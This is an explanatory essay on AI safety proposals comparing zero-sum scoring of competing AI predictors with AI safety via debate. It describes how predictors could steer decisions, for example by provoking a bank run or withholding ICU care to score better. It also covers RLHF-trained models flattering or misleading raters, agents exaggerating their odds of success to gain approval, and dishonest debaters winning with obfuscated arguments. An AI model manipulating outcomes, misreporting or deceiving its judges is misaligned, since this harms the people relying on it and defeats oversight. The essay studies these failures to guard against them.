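# Zero-sum competition between AI predictors compared with AI safety via debate

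## The problem: an AI adviser that gains by influencing people

Zero-sum competition between AI predictors and AI safety via debate are two proposals for getting trustworthy information from AI systems that know more than the people consulting them. In zero-sum competition, several systems forecast the results of a decision, and each is rewarded according to how much more accurate it is than its rivals. In debate, two systems argue before a person, who declares a winner. The proposals share a payoff structure but were designed to address different problems.

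The faults are easiest to see with a single system, such as an AI adviser that a city government consults about roads, budgets and epidemics. The city is the principal, meaning that it asks the questions and acts on the answers. Researchers call a powerful system that only answers questions an oracle AI. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note that an oracle could be safer than a system that pursues goals on its own. But developers still have to train the oracle on some reward, and people act on its answers.

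If a developer rewards the adviser for accuracy, it may gain by making the world easier to predict. If the developer instead rewards it for answers that people approve of, it may gain by giving answers that only look good.

### Rewarding accuracy

A single outcome can't prove a forecast of 70 percent right or wrong, so the standard way to score probabilities is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a predictor its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimates. The log score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The logarithm of one is zero and logarithms of smaller probabilities are negative, so the best possible score is zero.

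Suppose the adviser believes that rain tomorrow has a 70 percent chance. If it reports 70 percent, its expected log score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61. If it reports 90 percent, the expected score falls to 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or about −0.76, because the large penalty on dry days outweighs the small gain on wet ones. A report of 50 percent gives −0.69. The honest report of 70 percent gives the highest expected score. In general, write S(p, q) for the expected score of reporting p when the true distribution is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if the maximum occurs only at p = q. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the log score with its sign reversed is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

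The guarantee holds only if neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij recall in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Rain meets the condition, but traffic does not, since drivers who hear a forecast of jams take other roads. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative" for predictions that change the chance of the outcome they are about. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the further examples of inflation forecasts, which change what consumers buy, and crime forecasts, which change where police patrol.

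Under the log score, honest forecasts score better on average when the outcome is more certain. An honest forecast of 50 percent has an expected score of −0.69, compared with −0.61 for 70 percent and −0.33 for 90 percent. A predictor that can influence what happens therefore gains by pushing the outcome's probability towards zero or one, whichever is easier.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, the chance of a run then becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which equals the published forecast at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The authors call these forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty, since each matches what the predictor believes after publishing it. Depositors would much prefer 10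 percent, but the log score is the same at 10 and 90 percent.

The problem gets worse if the predictor can choose forecasts that aren't fixed points. With the log score and the same formula, the highest-scoring forecast is about 97 percent, which makes the run about 94 percent likely and gives an expected score of −0.25. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore bring on the run and slightly overstate its probability. The formula is invented, and with another one the highest-scoring forecast might calm the depositors. Either way, the score contains no term for whether the bank survives.

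The overstatement occurs beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, and in their simulations errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Hudson's extreme case is a very capable system that could improve its score by killing people, because dead people are far more predictable than living ones.

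Developers mostly train predictors on past data, where no forecast could have changed the outcome, so it is unclear why a predictor would learn to exploit its influence. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. A model might search among candidate forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Commercial competition might favour models that score well for whatever reason. A model trained on historical data might generalise badly once people read its forecasts. Or developers might build powerful models by some process other than today's gradient-based training, which adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score. These possibilities remain untested, because Hudson's experiments deliberately built the influence into a toy environment and so don't measure how often ordinary training would lead predictors to exploit it.

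One remedy is to ask for conditional predictions, which state what will happen if the principal takes a particular action. Climate scientists, for example, project temperatures for several levels of pollution without saying which level governments will choose. Boeken and colleagues show the benefit with a simplified example of an epidemic. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high forecast leads to distancing, which prevents the infections, while a low forecast leads to no distancing, so the infection spreads. The pair of conditional forecasts "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct regardless of who reads it.

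Conditional prediction can still reward an adviser for influencing the decision. The city will either build the bypass or not, so only the forecast for the option it chooses can be checked. If the adviser says that the bypass will fail, the city drops the plan and nobody finds out whether the warning was true. An adviser rewarded on the forecast that gets checked can therefore gain by talking the city out of whatever is hard to predict. Competition between predictors is meant to remove this incentive.

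### Rewarding approval

Many questions, such as whether a contract is fair or a proof is sound, never produce an outcome that anyone could score. The obvious alternative is to have people rate the answers, which developers do on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers by comparing them. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. The human ratings measure whether an answer looks correct to the person rating it.

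In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behaviour in check. Some expert testers had thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the users who tried it in advance liked it.

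It is harder to establish whether standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. When the training reward came from general human preferences, approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7 percent of its answers before training and 70.2 percent after.

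Those figures need a strong caveat. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code for their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories so short that some 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way can hardly learn to give correct answers, so it would be unsurprising if it learned to give convincing ones instead. When the critics fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the effect disappeared. However, they repeated only one of the settings and did not use human judges. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far standard training leads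 models to act on it.

Approval also doesn't explain every case of flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the flattery they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the flattery score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Replacing the approval reward with a better one would not remove the flattery that models learn before preference training.

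### Manipulating an outcome, misleading a listener

The two faults are distinct, because a true statement can have the first. If the newspaper's AI forecasts a 90 percent chance of a bank run, and the forecast itself raises the chance to 90 percent, then its readers hold a correct belief, but the forecast has still done harm by making a run more likely.

Misleading a listener, by contrast, changes what they believe but not the facts. If an adviser praises a bad contract, the contract is no worse than before, and the harm comes from the client's false belief that it is good. A correct answer would have prevented that harm.

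The faults can also occur together. The adviser that falsely says the bypass will fail misleads the city, and so changes which road gets built and which forecast gets scored. Competition between predictors aims to remove the gain from steering the outcome, while debate aims to correct the false belief by giving another system a reason to expose it.

### Where the two proposals came from

Debate is the older of the two proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of human supervision. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided. The paper proposes training a second system to point out these flaws and letting the first system reply. The two systems are called debaters, and the person who decides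 which one wins is called the judge.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the scheme with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller could have missed both facts, but can weigh them once the debaters raise them. The scheme rests on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true in any given setting is, the paper says, an empirical matter.

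The proposal to make predictors compete appeared in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Hudson developed it in a December 2024 paper subtitled *Zero-Sum Competition Avoids Performative Prediction*. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published a version as Hudson (2025), *Joint Scoring Rules*, with *Competition Between Agents* in the subtitle instead. The proposal responds to research on forecasting and decisions rather than human supervision. Economists and computer scientists had shown that, under broad conditions, a principal who always takes the best-looking action cannot get honest conditional predictions from a single expert, so Hudson proposed consulting at least two.

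Both proposals use a zero-sum payoff, in which one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. For example, when two friends bet ten euros on a football match, the winner gains the ten euros that the loser pays. In Hudson's scheme, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. In debate, one debater wins and the other loses.

Both also rely on the idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only its own. For the bank's depositors, everyone leaving their money in is one equilibrium, because nobody gains by withdrawing alone. Everyone rushing to withdraw is another, because nobody gains by being the only one to wait, and it ruins the bank. So a proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule out dishonest equilibria or show that training would reach the honest one.

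How much the two proposals have in common depends on three questions. The first is what each must assume. Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, while Irving and colleagues need a judge who can recognise a good refutation after hearing it. The second is whether the schemes fail in the same ways, given that an observed outcome settles the score between predictors and a person's verdict settles a debate. The third is whether a principal can combine them so that each covers a weakness of the other, or whether the combination would have the weaknesses of both.

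## How scoring predictors against each other removes the gain from manipulation

A city that asks for conditional predictions about its bypass can check only the forecast for the option it picks. Othman and Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this gives a lone adviser an incentive to lie under any symmetric scoring rule, if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no extra points when the principal gets the outcome they wanted.

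### The impossibility result for a lone predictor

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a principal who wants a good outcome chooses between two actions. Action 1 produces a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. If the predictor reports both probabilities honestly, the principal takes action 1, and the predictor's expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.693.

Suppose the predictor instead reports 0.2 for action 1 and stays honest about action 2. Action 2 now looks better, so the principal takes it, and the predictor's expected score becomes 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.562. The lie raises the predictor's score by 0.131 and halves the principal's chance of a good outcome. The principal won't detect the lie, because action 1 is never tried.

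Any other symmetric scoring rule would have the same problem. It would give an honest forecast of 25 percent the same expected score as an honest forecast of 75 percent, and if it is strictly proper, the expected score must rise as honest forecasts move away from 50 percent. An honest forecast of 50 percent therefore has the lowest expected score, so the predictor gains by steering the principal away from a 50 percent chance, even when the alternative is worse.

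Hudson describes how this could happen in an intensive care unit. Among one type of patient, 90 percent die without extra care and 20 percent die with it. An honest predictor expects a log score of −0.500, because the doctors provide the care and the outcome remains somewhat uncertain. If the predictor instead claims that more than 90 percent would die even with extra care, the doctors withhold the care, 90 percent of the patients die, and the expected score improves to −0.325.

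Consulting more experts doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who must hire one of two developers and asks a market of experts how likely each is to finish a project on time. The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts are 60 percent for developer A and 80 percent for developer B, but one expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. That expert can improve only the forecast for A, and so profits only if the manager hires A. The expert can ensure this by pushing the forecast for B below 70 percent. The expert still cares who gets the job, because there is more room to improve the forecast for one developer than for the other.

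### Scoring two predictors against each other

In Hudson's scheme, the predictors report on every action simultaneously, and the scoring rule compares their accuracy on the action the principal takes. Let S(p, q) again be the expected proper score for reporting p when the true distribution is q. With two predictors, X and Y, X's expected score is S(p_X, q) − S(p_Y, q), where all three distributions concern the action taken. Y's expected score is the negative of X's. With more predictors, each one receives its own proper score minus the average of its rivals' proper scores, and the total is still zero.

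The principal also needs a way to choose when the predictors disagree. Hudson's main theorem uses an optimistic decision rule, under which the principal judges each action by the most favourable prediction any predictor made for it and takes the one that looks best.

Here is Othman and Sandholm's example again with two predictors. Both know the true probabilities, and both report action 2 honestly at 0.25.

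| X's report for action 1 | Y's report for action 1 | Action taken | X's expected score | Y's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If X alone lies, the principal relies on Y's more favourable forecast and takes action 1, so X's false forecast is scored against the actual outcome. X's expected log score is 0.5 × ln 0.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.8, or −0.916, while Y's is −0.693. X's expected payoff is its score minus Y's, or −0.223.

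If both predictors lie, the principal takes action 2, but both have the same log score of −0.562, so each scores zero after the subtraction. Joint lying is not an equilibrium, because either predictor could do better by honestly reporting 0.5 for action 1. The principal would then switch to action 1, and the honest predictor would gain 0.223 while the other would lose the same amount.

The gain from steering disappears because a change of action affects both predictors' scores equally. Moving the principal from action 1 to action 2 adds 0.131 to the log score of each honest predictor, and the two additions cancel. A change that made the outcome harder to predict would also cancel, so the predictors gain nothing by causing one. For any given action, X can't influence the score of Y that is subtracted from its own, so X faces an ordinary proper scoring rule and does best by reporting its honest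 prediction.

### Why every equilibrium leads to the best action

Hudson proves the general result for any finite number of actions and outcomes and for two or more predictors. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, because a predictor that knows more than its rival about one action can again gain by steering the principal towards that action.

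If a predictor reports the truth about every action, no rival can have a higher expected proper score, whichever action the principal takes. Its expected score after the subtraction is therefore never below zero. In any equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing its own reports. A predictor with a negative expected score could gain by switching to the truth, so no predictor has one. Because the scores add up to zero, every predictor's expected score must then be exactly zero.

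Suppose some predictor makes an action look better than the best action really is. The optimistic principal will then take an action that at least one predictor has overstated. Any other predictor could report the truth about that action without changing the principal's choice, because the principal would still rely on the overstated forecast. If X and Y both gave action 2 a 60 percent chance of success, for example, X could correct its report to 25 percent. The principal would still take action 2 because of Y's forecast, and X would gain 0.253. Every predictor scores zero in equilibrium, so reports that let a predictor score above zero this way can't be an equilibrium.

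Suppose instead that some predictor understates the value of the best action. Any other predictor could report its true value. The optimistic principal would then value the best action correctly and take it, since no forecast makes another action look better than the best action really is. The truthful predictor would beat the one that understated and earn a positive score, so these reports can't be an equilibrium either. So in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and all the predictors forecast it honestly.

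The theorem therefore rules out harmful dishonest equilibria, although training might not reach any equilibrium. Hudson does not address how hard equilibria are to compute, reasoning that honest reporting by everyone is always one of them.

### When the predictors disagree

The proof depends on the principal being optimistic. A cautious principal would judge each action by its least favourable forecast. If X falsely declared action 1 certain to fail, the principal would take action 2. X would not be penalised for the false forecast, and Y couldn't change the decision by forecasting action 1 truthfully.

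But the optimistic rule is uncomfortable to follow when predictors disagree. If one forecasts that an operation will save the patient and another forecasts that it will kill him, the rule tells the surgeon to operate. Fully informed predictors in equilibrium would never disagree about the best action, but real ones will sometimes make mistakes. Hudson concedes that a principal may be unwilling to ignore half of the information when predictions conflict. If the predictors expect the principal to abandon the rule in such cases, the incentives that depend on it weaken.

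A less extreme rule, which Hudson calls mean-max, is to average the forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. It works with two predictors if the principal's preferences satisfy independence. This means that if the principal prefers one gamble to another, they still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this condition.

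Averaging can fail with three predictors. Suppose action 1 succeeds 90 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 80 percent of the time, but all three predictors report 10 percent for action 1 and 80 percent for action 2. Even if one predictor went to the extreme of claiming that action 1 always succeeds and action 2 never does, the average forecast would be 40 percent for action 1 and 53 percent for action 2, and the principal would still take action 2. No predictor can gain by changing its report alone, so the worse choice persists, although two predictors could gain by correcting it together.

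The principal can also pick a predictor at random and take whichever action it rates highest. This random-max rule works for two or more predictors. If both predictors understate action 1 in the original example, one that switches to honest reporting changes the principal's choice half the time. It gains 0.223 when that happens and loses nothing otherwise. Hudson's December 2024 version adds a compromise in which the principal nearly always uses the average of all the forecasts but occasionally leaves one predictor out of the average. Even a small chance of this restores the result for larger groups.

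### Forecasts for the actions the principal rejects

The theorem guarantees much less about forecasts for the actions not chosen. Those forecasts are never scored, so a predictor neither gains nor loses by reporting them honestly. In the running example, X could report 15 percent for action 2 instead of the true 25 percent, and neither the choice nor anyone's score would change.

A large enough lie is still risky. If X reports 1 percent for action 2, Y can claim 51 percent, and the optimistic principal will take action 2. Y's forecast is also wrong, but much less so than X's under the log score, so Y gains about 0.455. In this example, the threat rules out equilibrium forecasts for action 2 below about 8 percent. Forecasts above 50 percent are also ruled out, because the principal would take action 2 instead of action 1. Any forecast in between can occur in equilibrium.

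The margin depends on the scoring rule. Giving zero probability to something that can happen carries an infinite expected penalty under the log score, but a limited one under the Brier score, which penalises squared error. Even a forecast of zero for action 2 could therefore persist in this example under the Brier score. The forecasts may be good enough for a city that only wants to pick the better route, but it shouldn't treat the forecast for the rejected route as a reliable estimate of what would have happened there.

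A principal who wants honest forecasts for every action could adopt the rule of taking an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. Hudson proves that the only equilibrium is then for all predictors to be honest about every action. But the proof assumes that the predictors all know exactly the same probabilities. With even slight errors, the principal ends up taking an arbitrary action, so the rule is unsuitable for real models.

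Partial randomisation is more practical. The principal spreads some probability over the actions they would be content to take and gives unacceptable actions none. Hudson shows that, with an optimistic rule and mild conditions on how the principal's probabilities respond to the forecasts, the predictors report honestly about every action that has any chance of selection. The principal also assigns the same probabilities they would if they knew the truth.

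Honest forecasts of this kind would be useful for training other AI systems. Suppose a developer is training a system that proposes several actions but can carry out only one. The developer must reward the others based on their predicted results. If the predictors had distorted those forecasts to favour predictable actions, training would teach the system to propose predictable actions, whether or not the developer wants them.

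The principal can search a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking what will happen if they continue the search in each half, keeping the better half and repeating. About ten comparisons are enough for a thousand actions, and Hudson proves that the predictors still have no reason to mislead. Alternatively, the principal can first ask a predictor, outside the zero-sum contest, which action the principal will end up choosing, and then make a single comparison between that action and all the others together. Being able to search long lists quickly matters because actions need to be described in detail. A loose description, such as "build a bypass", leaves the predictors room to influence how the principal carries it out.

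### Other ways round the impossibility result

Hudson also proves that the zero-sum rule is the only symmetric scoring rule that gives the principal the best action in every equilibrium, whatever consistent preferences the principal has. The only variation allowed is adding an amount to a predictor's score that depends solely on its rivals' reports.

The definition of a successful rule in the later AAAI version of Hudson's paper includes a condition that was missing from the theorem in the December 2024 version. The condition is that, whatever action the principal takes, a predictor must do strictly worse by misreporting that action than by reporting it honestly. Without it, one could change the scores for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium and get a different rule with the same good equilibria.

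Hudson infers from the theorem that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers would have to build in zero-sum scoring deliberately. The inference holds if the scoring rules are symmetric and the principal insists on the best action. Earlier researchers found other solutions that drop one of these requirements and work with a single predictor.

#### Taking every action with some probability

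Chen and colleagues give up the guarantee that the principal takes the best action. Their principal must give every action some chance and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the principal takes action 1 with probability 0.99 and action 2 with probability 0.01. The score for action 2 is then multiplied by 100 when the principal takes that action, which exactly offsets its 0.01 probability. A predictor's expected total is therefore its expected score for action 1 plus its expected score for action 2, whatever probabilities the principal uses. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers that total by 0.223, and the predictor gains nothing by influencing the choice.

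This method needs no rival with the same knowledge, and it strictly rewards honesty about all the actions. However, the principal must sometimes take terrible actions, and Chen and colleagues prove that any method with this strict reward for honesty requires that. Making an action rarer also increases its multiplier, so the maximum the principal might have to pay grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero.

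Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a disastrous action just because a random draw selected it, and may not know their own exact probabilities. In machine learning, very rare actions would also require enormous amounts of training data. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) nevertheless tested payments of this general kind, based on strictly proper decision scoring rules, on simulated agents in a decision market. They report in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* that the agents could learn to solve a task that required them to pool what each knew.

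Hudson's principal can refuse bad actions, while the principal in Chen and colleagues' proof must leave some chance of taking them. The two proofs are compatible because they differ in what they assume and what they require. Chen and colleagues want experts with any beliefs to expect a higher score from honesty than from lying about any action. Hudson assumes that all the predictors know the truth, and the main theorem gives only weak incentives for honesty about the rejected actions.

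#### Giving the predictor a stake in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a principal who does pay the predictor more for outcomes the principal likes. In effect, the principal gives or sells the predictor shares in the project. If each share pays a dollar per unit of benefit to the principal, the predictor earns more when the project goes well, so it has an incentive to recommend the best action. If the principal offers shares at rising prices, the predictor buys until the next share costs more than the predictor expects it to pay, so the number it buys reveals how much benefit it expects. With several predictors, the principal must also stop them from betting against the shares, or some would profit if the project failed.

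The principal learns less by giving a lone expert a share of the benefit than by using zero-sum competition. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can't strictly reward a lone expert for forecasting any detail of the recommended action's consequences beyond its expected benefit without giving the expert a reason to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action leads to a single outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast would get an expected score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. An expert rewarded this way would recommend the bad action. Two equally informed predictors with a zero-sum score would give the principal the best action and an honest forecast of all its possible outcomes.

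Hudson objects to payment by results mainly because the principal has to put a number on how good each outcome is, which is difficult when outcomes are complicated. Payment by results can also go wrong if the outcome changes what the principal wants or their ability to report it. For example, an adviser paid according to its client's stated satisfaction could profit from an outcome that left the client unable to complain.

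I don't find the first half of that objection decisive.

Comparing forecasts may well be harder for a principal than rewarding results, because the principal must evaluate whole probability distributions over outcomes that nobody has seen yet, instead of waiting to evaluate the one outcome that happens. Zero-sum competition has a clearer advantage for principals whose preferences don't reduce to expected benefit, such as one who will accept a lower average benefit for a smaller chance of disaster.

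*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) lists zero-sum competition, along with decision scoring rules, among the methods that keep a forecast informative when the forecast determines which action is taken. The paper then considers a case these methods don't cover, in which an AI agent reports its chance of succeeding at a task. The report is scored for accuracy, but it also determines whether the agent gets permission to proceed, which the agent values for its own sake.

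Suppose the principal wants to approve only agents with at least a 50 percent chance of success. Misreporting lowers an agent's expected score by the square of the error, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. An agent with exactly a 50 percent chance would break even by claiming 80 percent, because 0.3 squared is 0.09. If the principal sets the bar at 80 percent, agents with better than even chances will exaggerate where necessary to reach it, and those with worse chances won't, because they would lose more than approval is worth. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar sorts the agents perfectly under any strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much to them. Subtracting a rival's accuracy score would not remove the incentive to exaggerate here, because it cancels only the gains that come through accuracy.

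### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The simulated principal had random preferences and chose actions by softmax, which gives every action some chance but favours those with higher expected benefit. Training accounted for how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so a model rewarded only for its own accuracy would learn to steer that choice.

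Models trained this way became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the principal's benefit levelled off at about the time the drop began. Hudson explains that the errors compound. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more it gains by steering the principal away from that action, and the weaker its incentive in training to correct the forecast.

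Other models were trained on a zero-sum score. In the "exact" version, a model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. The other version used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to draw two slightly different, competing predictions from one model. Both versions became more accurate about the actions taken and all the actions together, while the principal's benefit kept rising. The differences from the models without zero-sum scoring were statistically significant.

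In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and compared both zero-sum versions with a simpler method. The simpler method kept the training procedure from accounting for the forecast's influence, much as if the model were learning from historical records. The exact version performed like the simpler method because the two adjust the model in nearly the same way. The dropout version removed the steering faster and more fully than either, though its advantage was statistically significant only over the simpler method.

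It is unclear why dropout should help. Hudson's December 2024 version speculates that dropout led the principal to try a wider range of actions. The AAAI version suggests instead that small disagreements gave the more accurate predictor something to gain from having its action chosen.

The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors or first trained the models on historical data. But the main experiments don't test the theorem's strongest claim, which is about a principal who always takes the best action. They use a softmax principal, who has some chance of taking any action. Hudson also tried a principal who chose only among actions with above-median expected benefit, which is closer to the case in the theorem, and this made no major difference either.

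The competing predictions also came from copies or variants of a single model, so the predictors had nearly the same knowledge, as the theorem requires. Two separately trained models might differ more in what they know. The environment was too small to show how a large language model, or a system that deliberately searches for the highest-scoring forecast, would behave. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially ones that use real-world data.

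## How debate before a judge is meant to favour the truth

Debate replaces the observed outcome with a judge's verdict. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be identical to the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The payoff is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

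"AI safety via debate" suggests telling the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debates serve mainly as training. Afterwards the principal can take the opening answer without a debate, since a debater that expects a challenge should open with an answer that survives one. People don't have to judge every training debate. As in RLHF, developers can train a model to imitate human verdicts, and they can test it by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. If the question concerns something too long to read, such as a large website, the debaters show the judge short excerpts. The excerpts have to be genuine, because a debate can't settle a fact that stays hidden, such as how an unseen coin landed.

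A debate follows a single line of argument. In the holiday example, the debater who recommended Alaska can't switch to Hawaii after the opponent argues for Bali, and would lose because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The best opening answer is therefore one that the opponent has no good reply to. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from that position and count the score at the end.

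### The premise about lies

Debate rests on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. This is plausible because a liar has to defend a false answer wherever the opponent attacks it, while the honest debater needs to find only one flaw in the defence. The honest debater must be able to find that flaw, and the judge must recognise it when it is pointed out. If either condition fails, training can teach debaters to win with falsehoods, because their reward depends only on the verdict.

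Irving and colleagues hope that, if the premise holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will get close to such an equilibrium and produce debaters about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

### A false total for eight numbers

A small example shows how a weak judge can catch a strong liar. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of 3, 7, 2, 8, 5, 1, 9 and 4, which is 39. The judge has time to look at only one of the numbers. Alice claims the total is 43. Bob says it is 39 and asks her to give the total of each half of the list.

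| Round | Alice's claims | True values | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four: 20; last four: 23 | 20 and 19 | Last four |
| 2 | Fifth and sixth: 6; seventh and eighth: 17 | 6 and 13 | Seventh and eighth |
| 3 | Seventh: 9; eighth: 8 | 9 and 4 | Eighth |

The judge looks at the eighth number, sees a 4 where Alice claimed an 8, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the error in a different number, but she couldn't have avoided one. If she had given the true totals of 20 and 19 for the two halves in the first round, the judge would have noticed that they don't add up to 43. For two halves to add up to a false total, the total claimed for at least one of them must be false, and the same is true at every split down to a single number.

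If Alice had claimed 39, all her later claims could have been true, and Bob would have found nothing to dispute. Her best strategy against a competent opponent is therefore to give the right total. The judge's work also grows slowly with the length of the list. With a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the judge would do 20 additions and look at one number.

### The complexity result and what "optimal" hides

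Irving and colleagues generalise the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the judge can answer only questions it can solve within that limit. If one system gives it evidence, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku.

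A second system that replies to the evidence extends the range of questions further, and so does each additional round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

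The proof uses a standard theorem that every question in PSPACE is equivalent to asking which player can force a win in some two-player game. The game has polynomially many moves, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide who won. Alice plays first and argues for "yes", while Bob plays second and argues for "no". The debater arguing for the true answer can win whatever the other does, so optimal play always gives the right verdict.

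Debaters may need to do a great deal of computation to play optimally. Bob won the argument about the eight numbers because he could add them up and see which half was wrong. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving method to counting the prime numbers below some limit. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the judge would follow about 1,000 halvings and then test a single number. But Bob would have to know how many primes each half contains, and the fastest method the paper cites would need roughly 2^500 steps, which no computer could carry out.

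*AI safety via debate* calls these results analogies and says that trained models are not expected to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that debate can reach the truth even when the judge is limited. It leaves open whether real debaters can find the winning arguments, or whether training would lead them to do so.

### Obfuscated arguments

Researchers at OpenAI looked for such failures by having people play the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from late 2019 about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged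 questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The researchers then made the debaters split their arguments into short claims and continue with one disputed claim at a time, much as Bob did with the numbers.

That structure made evasion harder but left a more serious problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but if the argument has hundreds of steps and only a few are faulty, the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

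Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know RSA-2048 has some. But the dishonest debater claims that it has none below a certain value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the honest debater faces the same problem at every level.

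A suspicious judge might side with the honest debater anyway, but dishonest debaters could then win by claiming that a long, correct argument contains a flaw they can't locate. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

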